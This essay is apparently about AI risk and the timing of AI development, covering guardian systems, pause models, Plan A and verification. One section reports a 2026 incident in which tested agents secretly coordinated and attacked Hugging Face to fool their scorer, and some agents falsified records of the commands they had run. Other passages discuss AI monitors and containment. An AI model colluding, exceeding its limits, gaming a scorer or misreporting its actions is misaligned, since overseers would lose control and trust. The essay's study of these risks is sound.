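AI could also make rivals more trustworthy. Two governments might build a treaty into their automated armed forces in a way that each could verify. They might also let AI systems negotiate using secret information and then erase everything except the final agreement. These technologies could solve some of the problems that Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve, without putting anyone in charge of the world.

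One guardian system is not obviously safer than several. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per century of a failure that nobody can reverse from inside. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one fails in a century is 4.9%, but the other four might contain the damage. Leaving aside the risk of war between them, five systems are safer than one if the others would contain at least 80% of failures. That would be hard if the failed system had gained a large lead, and easier if all five were about equally strong.

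### How reliably current systems stay within limits

Both arrangements depend on AI staying within the limits people set. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

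OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared system for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been attempting tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they had found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check their methods. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They did so even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

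*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, although all the cases the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests.

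The attack is direct evidence against one assumption behind AI lock-in, that copies of an AI can be trusted to check one another. If three independent checkers each miss 1% of violations, all three will miss the same violation about one time in a million. If they share a flaw or cooperate to hide violations, the rate could be as high as 1%. The OpenAI agents cooperated without permission, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A developer therefore can't assume that AI systems are independent just because each runs in a separate container. The incident doesn't show that AI guards would collude, since these agents were not assigned to guard against one another.

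Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the attack seems more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete AI takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same AI.

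Cotra's forecast for early 2027 is about what agents will be able to do, but the later steps require agents that pursue power over long periods. The OpenAI agents were mostly trying to pass a test. One commenter on Cotra's essay suggests that they were only trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating secretly and interfering with the scorer helped them do so. Even then, a far stronger system with the same habit could do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Cotra also notes that the agents made little effort to hide from people, so future systems that do hide might not give such a clear warning.

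The investigation can't show how often AI systems break their limits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board were a small minority, but many of the others may never have found it. METR covered about one week, relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text acknowledges any removals important to the conclusions. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Another commenter praised an agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

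For stronger systems, the cause of the misconduct matters more than the number of agents involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would fix the underlying cause. If the cause was a few badly designed training tasks, better training might remove it. But if any training that strongly rewards success tends to produce such behaviour, more capable systems could be harder to control.

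Even a long record of good conduct would be far too little evidence that an AI could safely serve as a permanent guardian. To keep the risk of a fatal failure to 0.1% per century, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, establishing that with 95% confidence would take 300,000 years without a failure. Developers could accumulate those years faster by running many copies at once, but copies with the same flaw would tend to fail together, and no test fully reproduces the situation of a system that actually controls the world. Confidence in the guardian would have to come mostly from understanding how it works, which current methods do not provide.

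### A safe future and a good one

Even if AI held the risk of extinction near zero for a million years, humanity would not necessarily have existential security. The AI could also lock in a social order that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

Advanced AI could make harmful decisions permanent even without a tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a treaty enforced by AI could continue indefinitely, even after both sides regretted it. People might use new technology to make their own beliefs, or their children's, almost impossible to change. Societies may also have to decide how to treat AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems can suffer. A well-meaning government could permanently deny them protection, which could allow suffering on an enormous scale that later generations could not stop.

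A permanently bad order counts as a step risk, incurred when the order is locked in. Suppose the transition to advanced AI carries a 10% chance of extinction, and the order that follows has a 20% chance of being permanently bad. Then 90% of civilizations survive, but only 72% avoid an existential catastrophe.

An order that people can revise avoids some of this danger but may not last as long. For example, later generations might have a 1% chance per century of weakening the protective system and falling back into peril. If one relapse in six leads to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over the next 10,000 years is about 15%. A permanent order with a 20% chance of being bad would be worse over that period, and would be safer only over periods longer than about 13,000 years. One compromise, suggested by Bostrom's almost invisible singleton, is to fix only the protections against catastrophe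 and leave everything else open to change. People would still have to decide which protections to fix, but they could start with an order they can revise and make it permanent once they understood it better.

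## Does slowing AI shorten or lengthen the danger?

Whether delaying advanced AI improves people's chance of survival depends on the dangers they face in the meantime. Suppose that AI built today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that all other existential risks total 0.1% a year, and that safe AI would end them. (Ord's estimates imply slightly under 0.1% a year for everything except AI.) The chance of surviving the other risks during a ten-year delay is 99%. If the AI risk after the delay is p, the overall chance of survival is 0.99 × (1 − p), which is higher than the 80% chance without a delay only if p is below about 19.2%.

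If AI would not end the other risks, people would face them whether or not they waited, so any fall in AI risk would justify the delay. But if AI would end them and they ran at 1% a year, the AI risk would have to fall below about 11.6% to justify the delay.

By the same reasoning, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as AI risk, p, falls that year by more than the other risks' yearly rate multiplied by 1 − p. If safety research cuts AI risk by a tenth each year and the other risks run at 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. By then AI risk is just under 1%, and the overall chance of survival is about 96%. If the other risks run at 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years. If safety research achieves nothing, each year of waiting lowers the overall chance of survival.

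These calculations treat AI as dangerous only at the moment of launch. AI systems already in use may also be dangerous, in which case slowing down prolongs people's exposure to them.

### Gan's model of slowing down

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both kinds of danger. In his model, an AI developer divides a growing supply of computing power among paying customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard rate at any moment is

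[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best AI system, and Ḟ is how fast F rises. The state hazard h(F) comes from running a system that capable, and the step hazard k(F) comes from each advance to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards, for the present system and every later one.

Slowing AI raises the total state hazard, which is the risk that builds up the longer a civilization stays in a dangerous period. It does not by itself change the total step hazard, which is the risk of making the transitions themselves. But it also gives safety research more time to lower both.

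The model's main numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its AI forecasts. The period in question begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so Gan lets the developer reach each milestone at most 12 months late.

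The AI Futures Project gives the 18 months and the 75% only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both. Gan cites much lower estimates, including 25% by 2100 from a group of forecasters and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. His results therefore show how delay works under these assumptions and are not a forecast.

In the first scenario, safety research achieves nothing. Cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% extends the 18 months to 30 and raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. Making developers do their research with older AI systems raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time then comes late, when the systems are most dangerous.

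The results are very different if safety research works. Gan considers a developer that does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so keeping the original pace takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the developer can put the rest into safety research. The remaining risk is 2% at Gan's central value for the productivity of safety research, and 8% if productivity is 0.69 times that value. Customers would get no service for 30 months. A milder version, with seven and a half months of preparation and service resuming afterwards, leaves a risk of 8% at the central value.

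Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose the central value so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's example figure for a system of risk limits. The guarantees a regulator can make depend heavily on this productivity value. Suppose the regulator wants to guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the strongest system would have a state hazard about 57 times the cap if there were no safety knowledge, so research would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the central value, so the research takes about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months. If safety research might be less than about 0.57 times (17/30) as productive as the central value, no rule can guarantee both the cap and the maximum delay.

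This threshold depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later systems, but not on the 75%, because Gan sets the cap in proportion to the risk at full speed. The model also assumes that developers obey the rules and that someone can measure the hazard, which isn't yet possible.

### Whose survival counts

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

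In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone, launching it still raises people's life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

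Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety is improving. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. With 40 and 1,400 years of life left, these are 2.5% and 0.07%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months. Under the same assumptions about AI, the earlier calculation gave 29 years. The difference comes almost entirely from the danger that AI is supposed to end. For an individual it is a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, whereas for civilization it was a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe.

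Bostrom finds that long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting helps little. Giving less weight to the distant future tends to lengthen the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

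The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, now leaves them out. Present people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström, for one, cares about future generations, and he thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

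Most of Bostrom's result comes from his restriction to a single moral consideration. He states this restriction openly, and it is reasonable to study one consideration at a time, but someone who cares about the survival of civilization can't take his short delays as advice. His point that waiting has a downside still holds.

### An early pause or a late one?

Gan's model gives a simple test of whether to pause for another month. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the monthly growth in safety knowledge during the pause, and w the hazard of standing still with the current system. A month's pause then lowers cumulative hazard by about

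mA − w.

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a one-month pause reduces risk by about 0.117. As development continues, w rises because the current system becomes more dangerous, and A falls because fewer dangerous steps remain. From about month 16 of the 18, a pause adds more risk than it removes. If the developer shifts its capability researchers' computing power to safety work during the pause, that point comes about three weeks later.

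Bostrom and the AI Futures Project would both rather save most of the delay for later. The AI Futures Project argues that more capable AI can do more of the safety research and help governments manage the transition. Gan therefore tests what happens when later research is better. If research productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to about 15%. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end, and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is month nine. It then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% if it starts immediately.

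Three points is a small gain for the risk of waiting. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months, so a government that misjudged the pace of development could easily act too late. But Gan's main calculation covers only the 18 months. If superhuman AI remains dangerous after that, safety knowledge gained late would still be very useful, which strengthens the case for a late pause.

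Both sides also have political reasons. Bostrom warns that people may see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to accept another when it matters more. The AI Futures Project worries that governments that plan to wait may never act, and argues that an early, moderate slowdown would give them practice.

### Slowing down in one country

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Gan also cites a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

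The letter asked for international tools, but the AI Futures Project replied with proposals that the United States could adopt alone. It suggests starting with the simplest and working up to the hardest, using only one of the two middle options.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data beforehand and race ahead later |
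| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the added time comes before AI is most dangerous |
| Older AI for research | Do AI research only with systems at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep existential risk below a limit such as 1% per month per company | It relies on outside experts' judgement, which companies would try to influence |

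Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety research, so that a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would give its discoveries to competitors.

Gan compares rules like these under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lower the risk of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points across those sets. A risk cap lowers it by 74 points at best but raises it by 24 points at worst. In his main scenario, obeying the monthly cap for 30 months guarantees only that the total risk is below 77%, although the hazard in his simulations is usually far below the cap.

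Critics of a national slowdown fear that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American AI. A slowdown could lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their systems from theft. Still, slowing down alone would give the United States about a year of extra time at most.

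Companies can also pause voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable AI from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive when a developer is ahead, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But OpenAI's pauses each lasted about two weeks, whereas even the milder version of Gan's strategy needs seven and a half months.

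### A joint slowdown

Countries could buy much more time together. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree on a plan, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed one of the scenario's authors, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, list its four principles:

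1. Governments prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, so that research moves at a more normal pace.
2. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations stay private.
3. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that none gains overwhelming power.
4. Governments can undo the growth in computing power if the agreement fails.

In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. This AI then works on making superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working a hundred times as fast might need only a few years.

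During a pause at that level, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the later 2030s only 8% of Americans would have jobs. The pause would be dangerous on Gan's assumptions. A developer that reached this level at full speed would face a state hazard of about 0.6 a month. To hold the risk from ten years at this level to 5%, safeguards would have to cut that hazard roughly 1,400-fold. Plan A therefore depends on both reaching the right level slowly and keeping powerful AI under control for years.

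Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains how the plan is meant to do this. The AI would stay in guarded data centres with connections too slow for it to copy itself out. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch it and report anything suspicious to people. Nobody claims these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan delays building one. The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that they would contain even less capable AI, since the agents involved cooperated in ways their developer had not authorized.

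Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't allow for a much longer delay. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as New START did. A secret project could eventually catch up, and better chips might one day let people train dangerous AI in an ordinary university laboratory. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue too. He concludes that the right delay is "decades and not centuries".

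Arithmetic supports his worry about collapse. If an agreement has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, but only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty. A long delay helps only if people make good use of the early years or the agreement becomes more stable over time.

Plan A's creators give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse. Axios' *First look* lists political obstacles to the plan, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China.

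### A halt with no fixed end

Others want to stop AI development before it reaches the level at which Plan A pauses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The researchers concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing ahead would be worse.

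Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Suppose the risk is 95% today and would be 90% after a ten-year pause, with other extinction risks at 0.1% a year. The pause would then raise the chance of survival from 5% to about 10%. A century-long halt that cut the risk to 20% would raise it to 72%, even after accounting for the other risks over that century.

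Ord also supports a halt, although he thinks AI will probably not improve itself explosively and his median estimate for when AI could be capable of taking over the world is 2038. He told Wiblin (2026) that he prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause", because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Ord thinks nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe or legitimate. In late 2025 a coalition that included leading AI scientists, Nobel laureates and religious figures called for a similar prohibition. According to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the prohibition would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

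Bostrom worries that such a ban might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to leave the decision to the next. He also fears that a global system strong enough to enforce the ban could become totalitarian. A ban that lasts too long is less serious than extinction because people could still change their minds. But if it became permanent, the danger from other technologies would continue without whatever protection advanced AI could offer.

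### Racing

A careful developer gains little by slowing down if a careless rival then builds the technology first. Suppose the leader faces a 10% risk of catastrophe if it spends another year on safety and a 20% risk if it goes ahead now. If it waits, a rival may overtake it, with probability q, and launch a system with a 40% risk. The average risk from waiting is 10% × (1 − q) + 40% × q, which is below 20% only if q is less than one in three.

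Every developer may apply the same reasoning to its rivals, so all of them may hurry even though they would all be safer if they slowed down together. Ord rejects the idea that one country could safely win such a race and then dominate or disarm the other. He thinks a deal between the United States and China will look more plausible as increasingly capable systems make the danger visible.

Both governments would also have selfish reasons to agree. Alexander notes that China is behind, so an enforced tie would help it. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on their owner or help a president become a dictator, whereas AI could do either. The United States could therefore benefit from limits on its own AI as well as on China's.

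Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think threats of sabotage could restrain the race without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to gain sole control of advanced AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. This depends on sabotage being relatively easy and on each side being able to see what the other is doing. If a government mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, or answered sabotage with military force, the threats could lead to war instead of preventing it.

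### Verification

An agreement is much easier to keep if each side can check on the other. Most advanced AI chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and inspections, and move them to sites that both can monitor. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost a few billion dollars and to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Some of the equipment would take a year or two to develop.

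Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This depends on how efficient AI becomes. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argues that researchers might publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and controlling data centres would then no longer be enough. The commenter would restrict the spread of research, while Plan A would make it public so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. Secrecy would slow development but also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

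Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union proved that they had destroyed some of their nuclear bombers by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments could similarly destroy matching numbers of chips. But copies of a trained AI system can outlast the chips it ran on, so destroying chips only limits how many copies anyone can run and how quickly they can train new systems.

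### Unused computing power

Even a pause that everyone obeyed could make the danger worse once it ended. If companies kept building data centres in the meantime, they would resume development with far more computing power than when they stopped, which is known as a compute overhang. Kokotajlo expects they could have ten or even a hundred times as much. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples. After a two-year pause, development would resume four times as fast, leaving society much less time to adapt to each new level of AI.

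Faster development is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns from it, because the overhang then lets the developer move through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that each step is equally risky at any speed. If hurried steps are riskier, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, the pause could have no benefit or could raise the risk. Even if they are not, a pause from which nobody learns raises the risk in Gan's scenario when it starts after about month 13, because people spend the year living with a more dangerous system.

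Under Plan A, as described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, kill switches would let each government disable the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. This is meant to remove the overhang and return both countries roughly to where they started, so that neither gains by preparing for a breakdown. But the economy would by then depend on those data centres, so leaders might hesitate to shut them down, and a false alarm could do enormous damage.

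A simpler remedy is to build less computing power. Ord suggests limits on the handful of companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter who had worked on it suggests a version of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets research methods improve slowly. The commenter estimates that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would give up much of the wealth expected under the original plan and leave the world more exposed to a sudden discovery that made AI far more efficient, but it would also leave less unused computing power if the agreement failed.
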